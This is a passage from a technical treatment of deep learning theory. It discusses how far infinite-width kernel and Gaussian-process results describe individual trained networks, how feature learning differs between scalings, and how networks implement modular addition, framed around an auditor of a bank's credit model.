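The bracket is the part of the new applicant's initial score that the old record's initial score does not predict. It is 0.8 in network 1 and −0.6 in network 2. Training on the old record cannot remove it, because it is uncorrelated with the error that training corrects. Making the networks wider does not help either, because the bracket's standard deviation across networks is 0.8 even in the infinite-width limit. To reduce it, the bank would need records that resemble the new applicant more closely.

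Because the bank trains only the last layer, each wide trained network is one sample from the Bayesian posterior. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) identifies this as a case of "sample-then-optimize", an existing method of sampling from such a posterior. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) reviews the corresponding argument for noisy outcomes, where the loss includes a penalty on the weights. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a formula for such a sample, in which the error that the correction acts on includes random noise. Whether or not the outcomes are noisy, the Gaussian process describes the whole set of samples, while the bank deploys one of them.

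### What does hold for nearly every wide network

Several useful results about ensembles also apply to each individual network. They concern how signals travel through an untrained network, the order in which training removes errors, and, under a further condition, the average error on new inputs.

*Signal propagation at initialisation.* In many random networks the overlap between two inputs approaches a fixed value as the signal passes through the layers. Close to that value, each layer multiplies the remaining difference by the same factor,

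C · E[σ′(u) σ′(v)]

where σ′ is the slope of σ and (u, v) is the Gaussian pair from the kernel recursion. With a factor of 0.9, about 35 percent of the difference is left after ten layers and about half a percent after fifty. An engineer can therefore tell before drawing any weights whether a network of a given depth will start out with nearly the same hidden activity for all applicants. If the factor is 1, the difference no longer decays exponentially. Fischer and colleagues checked the predicted decay in randomly initialised networks with a slightly curved σ. They computed the overlaps directly from samples and also from the means over the data in a single network. The two results matched closely, and both followed the decay rate from the ensemble theory.

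The ensemble average of the signal's squared size is a good approximation for individual networks only if their depth is small compared with their width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) derives this for linear networks whose weight variance keeps the average constant from layer to layer. At layer ℓ of a network of width n, the squared size varies between draws with a relative variance of about 2ℓ/n. At layer 10 of a network of width 1,000, the standard deviation is about 14 percent of the average.

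The approximation fails when the depth is comparable to the width. Each layer of such a network multiplies the squared size of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. After 300 layers of width 100, the ensemble average of the squared size is unchanged, but about half of the networks have less than 5 percent of their initial value. A few networks with enormous signals keep the average at its initial value, so it is correct for the ensemble but describes almost no member. *The edge of chaos* (2021) states the general condition for its own use of self-averaging, which is that fluctuations around the mean must be sufficiently small.

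Suppose the neural tangent kernel T stays fixed during training. Its eigenvectors are the patterns of error over the training inputs that T only rescales, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. (Over all inputs, rather than a finite set, these patterns are called eigenfunctions.) By the training equation of the previous section, the part of the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so training removes patterns with large eigenvalues first.

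Suppose there are two past records, and the kernel T is 1 for each record with itself and 0.6 between the two. The error then has two patterns. In the first, both scores are too high by the same amount (eigenvalue 1.6). In the second, one score is too high and the other is too low by the same amount (eigenvalue 0.4). At time 2, about 4 percent of the first error and about 45 percent of the second remain. The initial errors differ from draw to draw, but the rates are nearly the same in every wide network because T is nearly the same.

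*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* proves that a sufficiently wide network stays close to its own first-order approximation throughout training, with probability arbitrarily close to 1 over the initial weights. The theorem assumes squared loss and a learning rate below a threshold. It supports applying the approximation to one network more directly than convergence in distribution does, since convergence in distribution compares only populations of networks.

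In the paper's experiments, the researchers also computed the tangent kernel from a finite network's own initial weights and used it to predict how the weights and outputs would change. On image classification tasks, these predictions agreed well with real training, and better than predictions from the infinite-width kernel. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the agreement could become much worse late in training. The order of learning is also uncertain for patterns with nearly equal eigenvalues, because small differences between draws of the initial weights can swap them. The order can change completely if training changes the hidden representations, since the kernel then changes too.

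A learning curve shows the average error on new inputs against the number of training records. Theorists usually calculate it for the ensemble, but an auditor wants the error of one network. The ensemble's curve applies to an individual network only if the uncertainty left after training is spread over many patterns. In the infinite-width limit, a trained network's function is the ensemble mean plus its own random deviation, and its squared error on new applicants includes the average square of that deviation over applicants. If one pattern, such as a general leniency, makes up most of the deviation, this average varies strongly between networks at any width. If k independent patterns contribute equally, its standard deviation is √(2/k) times its mean, so 200 patterns give a standard deviation of 10 percent of the mean.

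The credit experiment by Black and colleagues suggests that the error rate can self-average in practice even when individual decisions do not. On the Taiwanese data, each network's accuracy was close to the average, but the networks still disagreed about some applicants.

Self-averaging may not hold for every trained network. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* suggests that certain anomalies in trained weight matrices, which it calls correlation traps, can stop the error on new data from being self-averaging. This is only a possible effect, and it does not imply that whole layers behave erratically in every respect.

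### A probability over draws as evidence

The 60 percent in the example is still evidence about the bank's model. If the auditor knows only that the bank drew the initial weights from the stated distribution, trained the last layer on the one record and deployed the result, then 60 percent is the right degree of confidence that the model approves the new applicant. An auditor who answered "yes" for many models produced this way would be right about 60 percent of the time. The probability is a base rate, like the share of drivers of a given age who have an accident in a year.

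Roberts and Yaida make a similar case for studying ensembles, which show how trained networks typically behave and how a particular network may depart from that behaviour. For a self-averaging quantity the departures are small, so the base rate is close to certainty. At width 10,000, for example, the overlap between Ms A and Mr B lies between 0.14 and 0.18 in more than 99.9 percent of random networks. Statements that transfer to each member are thus the extreme case of a base rate, whereas for an applicant near the threshold, the base rate leaves the score from any one network uncertain.

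A base rate applies to a model only if the model came from the population the rate describes. Suppose the bank trained five networks with different seeds and kept the one that gave the new applicant the highest score. The probability of approval is then 99 percent, because the chosen network refuses only if all five do. Real selection is usually less blatant, but a developer also changes the population by trying several seeds and keeping the best on a validation set, or by using a different architecture from the one the auditor assumed. For example, if the different architecture gave a kernel value of 0.3 instead of 0.6 between the two applications, the mean would fall to 0.6, the standard deviation would rise to 0.95, and only 34 percent of draws would approve.

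More specific knowledge about the model also replaces the base rate. Suppose the model is network 2 and the auditor finds in the training record that its initial score for the new applicant was −0.9. Conditioning on that score alone gives the final score a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.48, which lowers the probability of approval from 60 to 22 percent. If the record also contains the initial score of −0.5 on the old application, the formula gives a final score of 0.6, so the new applicant is not approved. An auditor who can run the trained network gets the same answer from one query, without knowing the kernel, the initial weights or the population.

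## Features in the limit and in finite networks

To find out which features the bank's model uses, an auditor needs to know about its hidden layers. In the Gaussian-process limit, training does not change the geometry that these layers had at random initialisation. Training does change the hidden layers of finite networks, and it also changes them in some other infinite-width limits.

### Why the hidden layers do not learn

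Begin with Bayesian inference. The last hidden layer affects the probability of the observed outcomes only through the overlaps between its activations, because these fix the covariance of the scores. Bayes' rule gives

p(hidden layer | outcomes) = p(hidden layer) · p(outcomes | hidden layer) / p(outcomes)

The overlaps are self-averaging, so in the infinite-width limit every draw of the hidden layer has the same overlaps. Every draw then gives the outcomes the same probability, p(outcomes), so the fraction in Bayes' rule equals 1. The posterior of the hidden layer therefore equals its prior, whatever the outcomes were and however many the bank has. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, because it also influences the next layer only through its overlaps.

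At finite width the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose the network has one hidden ReLU layer, C = 2 and no biases, and the bank observes a noiseless outcome of 2 for Ms A. As before, the variance v of her score given the hidden layer has mean 1 and standard deviation √(5/n) across draws. An outcome as large as 2 is more probable when v is large, so observing it makes hidden layers with strong activations more probable. To first order, the mean of v rises by 7.5/n, or 0.075 at width 100 and 0.00075 at width 10,000.

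The function can still fit the data because many tiny changes to the output weights add up. In the same example, the posterior mean of output weight j is about 4σ_j/n, where σ_j is the activation of neuron j for Ms A. At width 10,000 and for an activation of 1, this is 0.0004. The weight's prior standard deviation is 0.014, so the observation shifts its mean by about 3 percent of a standard deviation. Summed over all the neurons, the shifts change her score by Σ_j (4/n)σ_j², which is 2, the change needed to fit the data.

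This explains the earlier result of Hron and colleagues that every weight except the output bias keeps its prior in the limit. The neurons in a layer are interchangeable, so the likelihood does not move any single weight far, whereas the output bias is one number that enters every score directly. We can conclude little about a finite network from this result, because the proof gives every network an infinite list of neurons, of which a network of width n uses only the first n. The limit applies to any fixed, bounded and continuous function of the weights as n grows, but it does not guarantee that, in a network of width 10,000, the average of a function of all 10,000 weights is close to its limit. Ms A's score, which moved by 2, is a function of all the weights in use.

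The sequence of ever wider networks does not end in an infinitely wide network that one could inspect. With weight variances of C/n, every weight shrinks to zero in the limit, and a network with zero weights returns its output bias for every applicant. One can instead keep the variances at 1 and put the factor 1/√n outside the weights, but Hron and colleagues show that the function computed from the infinite list of weights is then infinite or undefined. They found no satisfactory way to define a map from weights to functions at infinite width.

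In the limit, only the network's function reflects training, so an auditor has little to inspect inside the model. The hidden layers still contain information about each applicant, and a probe (a simple model trained to predict some property from the activations) might recover the postcode that the bank removed from the data. But a probe on an untrained network of the same architecture would succeed equally well, so the result would be evidence about the inputs and the architecture. The ledger of past applications explains the function's ensemble mean exactly, but it contains no learned features.

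### Two kinds of infinite-width limit

Gradient descent gives the same result under the scaling that produces the fixed tangent kernel, but not under every scaling. Yang and Hu (2020) show the difference in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* by following one training step in a network with one hidden layer.

Under the tangent-kernel scaling, a typical output weight W_j has size 1/√n. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the sum at hidden neuron j is W_j σ′(h_j), which also has size 1/√n. Any fixed number of training steps therefore moves each neuron's sum by only order 1/√n. The score still changes by order 1 in a single step, because each neuron's sum moves in proportion to its own output weight. The n contributions to the score then have size W_j², or about 1/n each, and all have the same sign, so they add up.

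The mean-field scaling shrinks the output weights to size 1/n and multiplies the steps of the first-layer weights by n to compensate. Each neuron's sum now moves by n · (1/n), which is of order 1 at any width. Training therefore changes which applicants the neuron responds to, and it also changes the overlaps.

| | Tangent-kernel scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output weight | 1/√n | 1/n |
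| Change in one hidden neuron during training | Order 1/√n | Order 1 |
| Overlaps in the limit | Keep their initial values | Depend on the training data |
| Function before training, in the limit | A draw from a Gaussian process | Zero for every input |
| Function after training, in the limit | Differs between networks | The same in every network |

The last two rows follow from the size of the output weights. With weights of size 1/√n, the central limit theorem applies to the sum that gives the score, and the score stays random. If the weights have size 1/n instead, the score is an average over neurons, and its randomness vanishes by the law of large numbers.

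Yang and Hu consider a family of scalings for deep networks. Each scaling is defined by exponents that set how a factor in front of each layer's weights, the initial variance of those weights, and the learning rate depend on the width n. From these exponents they calculate a number r such that training changes the last hidden layer's activations by an amount of order n^(−r). If r is negative, the activations blow up as n grows. They prove that every scaling that remains stable and changes the function falls into exactly one of two cases. If r = 0, the last hidden layer learns features and its overlaps change. If r is positive, the function evolves as it would in training with a fixed kernel, and the last hidden layer does not learn features.

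The tangent-kernel scaling has r = 1/2. So does the usual software default once the learning rate shrinks as 1/n, which stable training requires. The theorem covers fully connected networks where σ is the hyperbolic tangent or a smoothed ReLU and the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Some condition on σ is necessary, because a two-layer network with linear σ that trains only its first layer both learns features and follows a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu stress that the result for default scaling concerns the infinite-width limit, and that finite networks with default settings do learn features.

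Pretraining, which means training a network on plentiful data before adapting it to a task with few examples, therefore has no benefit in a kernel limit. Suppose the bank pretrains on millions of card transactions, discards the output layer, and trains a new one on a few hundred loans. The new layer's predictions depend on the earlier layers only through their overlaps. In a kernel limit, these overlaps are the same as in an untrained network, so the card transactions contribute nothing. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining still has no benefit if the bank then trains all layers on the loans.

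### Whether combinations of neurons can learn

Researchers disagree about whether this shows that networks in a kernel limit "can't learn features". The objection is that a feature need not be a single neuron. Researchers commonly look for features as directions in a layer's activations, and a proof that individual neurons do not change in the limit does not rule out learning such features, because many small changes across neurons might add up along one direction.

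Some directions in activation space do shift noticeably during training, even in a wide network. If training the first layer of the ReLU network at width 10,000 raises Ms A's score by 1, a typical neuron's activation moves by about 0.01. Treated as a vector, the 10,000 activations have length 71, and their change has length 1. Along a direction chosen without looking at the weights, the activations shift by about 0.01. Along the direction of the output weights, they shift by about 0.7, which is as large as their ordinary variation in that direction. The projection onto this direction is the score itself up to a constant factor, so its movement reveals nothing new. Other directions, which combine the output weights with the neurons' responses to past applicants, also move. But each input an auditor examines has only one change vector, so for 50 applicants, all the movement lies in a subspace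 of at most 50 dimensions, out of 10,000.

Training barely changes the hidden kernel. The overlap of Ms A's activations with themselves is 0.5 before training, and training changes it by (2f₀ + 1)/n, where f₀ is her initial score. For an initial score between −1 and 1, the change is at most 0.0003. In general, the change in an overlap is at most of order 1/√n, because it is the inner product of a vector with length of order √n and a vector with length of order 1, divided by n.

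Much of what people do with hidden activations depends only on the overlaps, including measuring distances and angles between applicants, predicting with a new output layer, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The variance along each leading direction grows in proportion to the width, so a movement of order 1 is negligible beside it. An auditor who has the initial weights could see the movement more clearly by subtracting the initial activations from the final ones. But in a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's difference is its output weight times a weighted sum of the training errors. The difference reflects how training corrected the score, and a new output layer could not use it.

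If the bank keeps the old output layer, the function learned in pretraining still carries over, even in a kernel limit. It becomes the starting point for the second task, replacing f₀ in the formula for the trained score, and helps only to the extent that it already agrees with that task. Suppose the new records leave part of an applicant's score undetermined, and the pretrained function correctly gives 0.8 for that part. If the new task codes default as 1 and repayment as −1, the reverse of the old coding, the correct value becomes −0.8. The error in that part is then 1.6, twice that of a network that started from zero. A network that had learned a useful feature would only need to reverse the sign of the weight attached to it.

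The objection is correct about some directions, and it refutes the claim that nothing inside the network changes. However, it does not show that the network learns features in the sense that matters for transfer or probing, because the representation has the same geometry as before training.

### How far trained networks depart from the kernel limit

The most direct test is to compare a real network's hidden kernel with the one the limit predicts. In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison (2020) did this for a 34-layer ResNet, an image network in which shortcuts add a block's input to its output. He trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At each stage of the network, he computed the similarity of every pair of test images and correlated these similarities with those from the corresponding infinite network.

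Before training, the correlation between the finite and infinite networks' kernels was high at every layer, though somewhat lower in the later ones. After training, it was only about 0.5 at the first layer and fell to almost zero towards the output. Finite width alone cannot explain this drop, because the untrained network had the same width and resembled the infinite one. Aitchison also compared the hidden kernel with a label kernel, which is 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise. After training, this correlation was strongly positive and rose from layer to layer. The last layer's kernel had about ten large eigenvalues of roughly equal size, one for each class, followed by much smaller ones. In the infinite network, the eigenvalues decayed smoothly as a power law at every layer.

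The experiment covers one architecture and one dataset, but the effect is very large. The result reverses the earlier conclusion about probes. In this network, the last hidden layer groups images in a way that depends on the labels, so an auditor who probes that layer can find out something about what the model has learned.

Yang and Hu tested the consequence for pretraining. They computed the infinite-width limits exactly for Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it, and for recognising handwritten characters from a few examples each. In a plot of the word representations, American cities and states were scattered at random in the kernel limit but formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit. The feature-learning limit also outperformed both the kernel limit and finite networks on the two tasks. Finite networks trained with the same scaling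 as the feature-learning limit approached it as their width grew. This shows that the loss of features in the kernel limit comes from its scaling rather than from width itself.

Prediction errors are less direct evidence. Liu, Tai and colleagues (*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, 2025) trained networks of width 10,000 with one and two hidden layers and compared them with regression using the tangent kernel. In each of 50 trials, they simulated 1,000 cases with 15 input columns and used two thirds of the cases for training. They drew the outcomes from a Gaussian process whose kernel was the one-layer tangent kernel.

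| Method | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.207 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 0.192 |
| Regression with the one-layer tangent kernel | 0.063 |
| Regression with the kernel of untrained one-layer networks | 0.063 |
| Regression with a Laplace kernel, unrelated to networks | 0.104 |

Liu and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer reduced the networks' error by about 7 percent. The same addition changed the error by a tenth of a percent or less in two of the three versions of the tangent kernel they tried, and raised it by about 3 percent in the third. They conclude that the equivalence between trained networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice.

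Even if the theorem held exactly, a single trained network would differ from the regression, because it keeps some of its random initial function while the regression gives the ensemble mean. This difference is too small to explain the whole gap. The tangent kernel T is the kernel K of the untrained networks plus a contribution from the first layer, so the regression's average squared error is no larger for a function drawn from K than for one drawn from T, as the outcomes were. If the networks' initialisation matched the kernel, the leftover randomness would add at most a second error of 0.063, for a combined error of at most 0.089, less than half of what the networks showed. The rest could come from unfinished training, the finite width, the size of the training steps or movement in the hidden layers, and these causes can't be separated using the prediction errors. The networks also had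 nothing to gain by learning features from these data, because the fixed kernel was already the right one. The experiment is good evidence against treating a given wide network as a kernel regression, but weak evidence about why the two differ.

Existing proofs gave no reason to expect close agreement at such widths. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network with one hidden layer stays near its initial kernel throughout training. For small examples with the hyperbolic tangent, these conditions require between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ neurons. The conditions are sufficient but may be far from necessary, so a narrower network could still behave like its kernel.

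A calculation by Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, indicates when the departure should be large. They expand the predictions of a Bayesian network in powers of one over the width, starting from the Gaussian process. The expansion converges poorly unless the number of training examples P is much smaller than the width, which is typically about 1,000 neurons in a fully connected network and 100 channels in an image network. Most training sets are far larger. The first correction that involves feature learning is of order

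P² Δ³ / n

where Δ is the typical error that the Gaussian process leaves. If Δ² falls in proportion to 1/P, a rate that other researchers have measured in some settings, the correction grows as √P/n. A hundred times as much data at the same width then makes it ten times as large. If Δ² falls only as 1/√P, which lies in the range measured in other settings, the correction grows more than 300-fold. Ringel and colleagues use a rough approximation for the effect of finite data, and a large correction means that the expansion has broken down, so these factors indicate a direction and are no forecast for any network. The direction is still informative, because it means that adding data at a fixed width takes a network further from the Gaussian process.

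None of these experiments measured the kernel of a large language model, so the arguments about such models are indirect. Developers pretrain these models on text and then adapt them to other tasks with great success. The kernel limit cannot account for this, which Yang and Hu regard as a fatal weakness in a model of practical networks. Ringel and colleagues argue that if a linear equation described a trained transformer, the architecture of current language models, the transformer would be equivalent to a linear model. Researchers have studied linear models extensively without getting comparable performance from them. Both arguments make it unlikely that a language model stays in the kernel regime, but neither shows how far a particular model has moved from it, or in which layers.

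*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, fairly summarizes the scope of tangent-kernel theory. The theory explains why wide networks can fit a finite training set and what controls how fast they do so, but it does not fully explain how practical networks form representations from data, transfer them to other tasks or become robust.

### What theories of feature learning restore

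Two groups of theories let the representations depend on the data. One keeps the width finite, and the other changes the scaling and then takes the width to infinity.

In a finite network the overlaps vary from draw to draw, which Ringel and colleagues describe as a fluctuating kernel. Conditioning on the data can then give more weight to draws whose kernel fits the outcomes, just as the outcome of 2 gave more weight to hidden layers with strong activations. In the expansion above, the corrections that are linear in the outcomes are equivalent to using a slightly different fixed kernel. Feature learning appears in the terms that are cubic in the outcomes, because in those terms the outcomes help determine the kernel applied to them.

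Aitchison calculated that in fully connected linear networks, where σ leaves its input unchanged, the variance of the kernel between draws is proportional to the number of layers divided by the width. Deep and narrow networks therefore have the most flexible kernels. He also found that, at the most probable setting of the weights, the hidden kernels change smoothly from the kernel of the inputs to the kernel of the labels, apart from an overall scale. For example, if a pattern over the training cases has strength 1 in the input kernel and 16 in the label kernel, its strength in the three hidden layers of a network is 2, 4 and 8. For networks sampled from the posterior, the result depends on the ratio of the width to the number of outputs. If the two are equal, the kernels follow the same path, and if the width is much greater, they stay at the input kernel. The trained ResNet was neither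 linear nor a sample from a posterior, but its kernels also approached the label kernel from layer to layer.

The feature-learning limits of Yang and Hu rest on a different simplification. At any given point in training, the activations of the neurons in a layer of a wide network behave almost like independent draws from one distribution. Training changes this distribution, and the theory describes it at each step. The distribution need not be Gaussian, and the kernel can change. Mean-field theories of this kind can therefore describe a layer in which many neurons learn to respond to the ratio of debt to income, although few did at initialisation.

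Feature-learning limits also change what the ensemble implies about one network. In the earlier example with one past record and a fixed kernel, 60 percent of wide networks approved the new applicant. In a feature-learning limit the trained function is no longer random, so nearly all sufficiently wide networks make the same decision about the applicant, unless the applicant's score is exactly on the threshold. The overlaps after training are equally predictable. This assumes that the networks see the same data in the same order, with the same learning rates, and that the number of training steps does not grow with the width. The credit networks of Black and colleagues were evidently not in such a limit, since they often disagreed about the same applicant.

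One practical success suggests that some predictions hold for networks of ordinary size. Developers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network, then use scaling rules from this theory to transfer them to a large one. Ringel and colleagues report that these rules are based on solutions for the very beginning of training but appear to work throughout it, and that nobody has yet explained why. This success supports using the rules to choose settings, but it is much weaker evidence that two networks of different width have learned the same features.

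Even an accurate theory would describe a population of networks in the first case and a population of neurons in the second. Ringel and colleagues compare this to work on 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. Physicists can predict from the ratio of constraints to variables whether a typical large instance is easy to solve. They avoid the difficulty of the problem by averaging over instances, but the prediction does not solve any particular one. Ringel and colleagues also warn that a theory's equations may be harder to solve than the network is to train.

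Such a theory could still help with the question about features. Suppose it predicted, for the bank's data and training recipe, that a tenth of the neurons in the first hidden layer come to respond to the ratio of debt to income. No kernel limit could yield this claim about learned features, and from it the auditor would know what to look for. The theory would not identify the neurons, so the auditor would still have to find them in the model and test whether the score depends on them. If the auditor found none, the theory might be inaccurate at this width, or the bank might have trained the model with different data or settings from those it recorded.

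## One function, several mechanisms

Different sets of weights can compute the same function. Sometimes the difference is trivial, such as swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections. In other cases the internal computation differs too, so an auditor who knew the bank's score for every possible application would still not know how the network computes it.

### Two circuits for the absolute value

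Suppose a network has one input, x, and should return its absolute value, |x|. All the test inputs lie between −10 and 10. Two small networks of ReLU neurons pass this test:

A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

B(x) = ReLU(10 − x) − 10 + 2 ReLU(x)

Network A has one neuron for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. In network B, the first neuron computes 10 − x for every test input. Subtracting 10 leaves −x, which is correct for negative inputs. For positive inputs, the second neuron adds 2x, which gives x.

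| Input | Neurons of A | Output of A | Neurons of B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 and 3 | 3 | 13 and 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 | 7 and 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 and 0 | 20 | 0 and 20 | 30 |

Above 10, the first neuron of B returns zero, so B outputs 2x − 10 instead of |x|. Tests on inputs between −10 and 10 cannot reveal this error. Subtracting a third neuron, ReLU(x − 10), corrects it and makes B equal to |x| for every number. A and B then compute the same function, but their neurons still do different things. If we switch off the neuron ReLU(x) in both networks, A returns 0 for an input of 3, while B returns −3.

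*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every recurrent network (one with loops) there is a feed-forward network that responds to each input with the same distribution of outputs after any chosen delay. In one of the paper's pairs, the input reaches the output through all the other units in the recurrent network, but along a single path in the feed-forward one. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two networks, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches the same odds after about four trials.

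A Gaussian process constrains the mechanism even less, because it does not fix the function either. The probability it gives to a set of outputs is the total probability of all the weight settings that produce those outputs. Network A and the corrected network B contribute to the same total, and the total does not show how much each contributes.

The Gaussian-process limit may not even determine the number of layers. If σ leaves its input unchanged, with B = 0 and C = 1, the kernel recursion returns the same kernel at every layer, so a network with one hidden layer has the same limit as a network with twenty.

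### How a network adds on a clock face

The best-studied trained example is modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic mentioned earlier. On a clock with 29 hours, 20 + 15 = 6, because 35 is 6 more than 29. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on 30 percent of all pairs for a clock with P = 113 hours. The networks first memorised these pairs and only much later answered the remaining ones correctly. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights:

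1. The embedding, a table with one list of values for each number, places a on a circle at the angle 2πka/P. It stores the cosine and sine of this angle, and does the same for b. The whole number k is the *frequency*, the number of times the circle goes round as a runs from 0 to P.
2. The middle layers compute the cosine and sine of the sum of the two angles, using identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.
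3. For each possible answer c, the output layers compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P). This equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
4. The output layers add up these cosines over several frequencies.

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing them reduced its accuracy to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This intervention is much stronger evidence for the mechanism than correct answers would be.

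The last step matters because one frequency barely separates the correct answer from its neighbours. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) found a transformer that used frequencies 1 and 12 in a run with P = 29. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.977. With frequency 12 alone, that same wrong answer scores −0.857. If both frequencies have equal strength, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 2 or 5, score 1.38, so the correct answer's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.62.

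*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) builds on Nanda and colleagues' setup and reports six new training runs with different seeds, which produced different leading frequencies.

### Why the ensemble favours no frequency

When P is prime, a symmetry explains the variation. We can relabel the numbers in any network for P = 29 by giving each number a the weights that belonged to 2a, at both the input and the output. The relabelled network still adds correctly, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but all its frequencies double. A network that used frequencies 1 and 12 now uses 2 and 24, and frequency 24 gives the same circle as 5, traversed in the opposite direction.

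Before training, the original and relabelled networks are equally probable, because the weights for different numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution. If relabelling also leaves the training data unchanged, training the relabelled network gives the relabelled result, so networks with frequencies 1 and 12 are exactly as common in the ensemble as networks with 2 and 5. Multiplying by other numbers gives five more pairs with the same probability: 3 and 7, 4 and 10, 6 and 14, 8 and 9, and 11 and 13. Each of the 14 available frequencies appears once in these seven pairs.

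The ensemble therefore favours no single frequency, although each such network uses only some of them. If every network used two, each frequency would occur in one network out of seven. An auditor who averaged the strength of each frequency over the ensemble would find all 14 equally strong, which is not true of any one network. Pairs of frequencies need not be equally common, because no relabelling turns 1 and 12 into 1 and 2, and training may favour one of these pairs over the other.

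The argument needs a symmetric distribution of initial weights, but individual draws from it are not symmetric. By chance, some frequencies are stronger than others in the initial embedding. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) drew ten initial embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new random values for the other weights and a new choice of training data every time. Only three to five frequencies typically remained after training. A frequency's initial strength had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it remained. When Ding and colleagues amplified one frequency far above the rest before training, it remained in nearly every run. At ordinary strengths, an auditor with the initial weights could predict which frequencies would remain better than from the base rate alone, as with the initial scores in the loan example, but not with certainty.

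The order of the training data can also break the symmetry. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes networks for P = 9,973 that received their data in the same order throughout training. The frequencies that emerged reflected periodic patterns in that order, even when the order was a random permutation. An ensemble whose networks all shared one such order would favour some frequencies. If each network had its own random order, the symmetry would return, but only for the ensemble as a whole.

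If P is not prime, the frequencies are not all equivalent. On a clock with 66 hours, frequency 11 puts the numbers at only six points on the circle, while frequency 1 uses all 66, so no relabelling turns one into the other. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that fewer neurons may have a frequency that divides P.

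Finally, some networks use all the available frequencies rather than only a few. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on modular addition with P = 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, but together the neurons used all 11. For a simplified version of the network, they prove that a neuron's initial weights determine which frequency it keeps. A frequency has an advantage if it starts out strong and has well-matched phases in the weights into and out of the neuron.

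In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), a similar network had nearly equal numbers of neurons for each frequency. The ensemble predicts these numbers well, but not the frequency of neuron 17.

The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer greatly reduced the number, which then grew only with the logarithm of P. Of Lin's two networks for P = 29, the transformer used two frequencies and the network with one hidden layer used all 14.

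Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, explain why Fourier frequencies appear in networks trained on modular addition, but not which frequencies a given network keeps. The statistics of the training data have a cyclic structure, under which different frequencies evolve almost independently early in training.

### Same answers, different circuits

All these networks choose the same answers, but their scores differ, so they compute the same function only if "function" means the chosen answer. The network with frequencies 1 and 12 gives its second-highest score to answers that are off by 2 or 5, while the network with frequencies 2 and 5 gives it to answers that are off by 1 or 12. An auditor who saw all the scores could therefore work out the frequencies without examining the network's internals. The differences can be large. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026),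 networks that differed only in their initial weights had scores with a correlation of just 0.446.

Even at a single frequency, a network can add in more than one way. McCracken and colleagues describe two known circuits, the "clock" and the "pizza". The clock adds the two angles as in the steps above. The pizza averages the two points on the circle, and the direction of their midpoint gives the sum. Earlier researchers had found both circuits, sometimes within one network, and had interpreted them as different algorithms.

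McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. Each neuron is active when the answer lies in a certain group of numbers close together on the neuron's circle. Different frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the correct answer lies in all the relevant groups. This description also fits networks with several hidden layers.

Whether the networks share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish the strong universality hypothesis, that similarly trained networks develop the same features and circuits, from the weak one, that they follow common principles but implement them in partly arbitrary ways. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. The results support only the weak hypothesis,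 because the networks all used the same general algorithm but the components they learned and the order in which they learned them varied between random seeds.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes an intermediate view, that networks with different seeds learn the same features, but along directions that match only after one network's activations are rotated. If this is right, an auditor who had identified a feature in one of the bank's networks could transfer the result to another, but would still need the second network's activations to find the rotation.

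He, Wu and colleagues looked for such differences in other tasks. They replaced the activations of a few components with those from another input and checked whether the output changed accordingly. They count the size of a circuit as the smallest number of components for which this succeeds more often than a chosen threshold. They trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100 percent accurate, but with a threshold of 90 percent, the circuit had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

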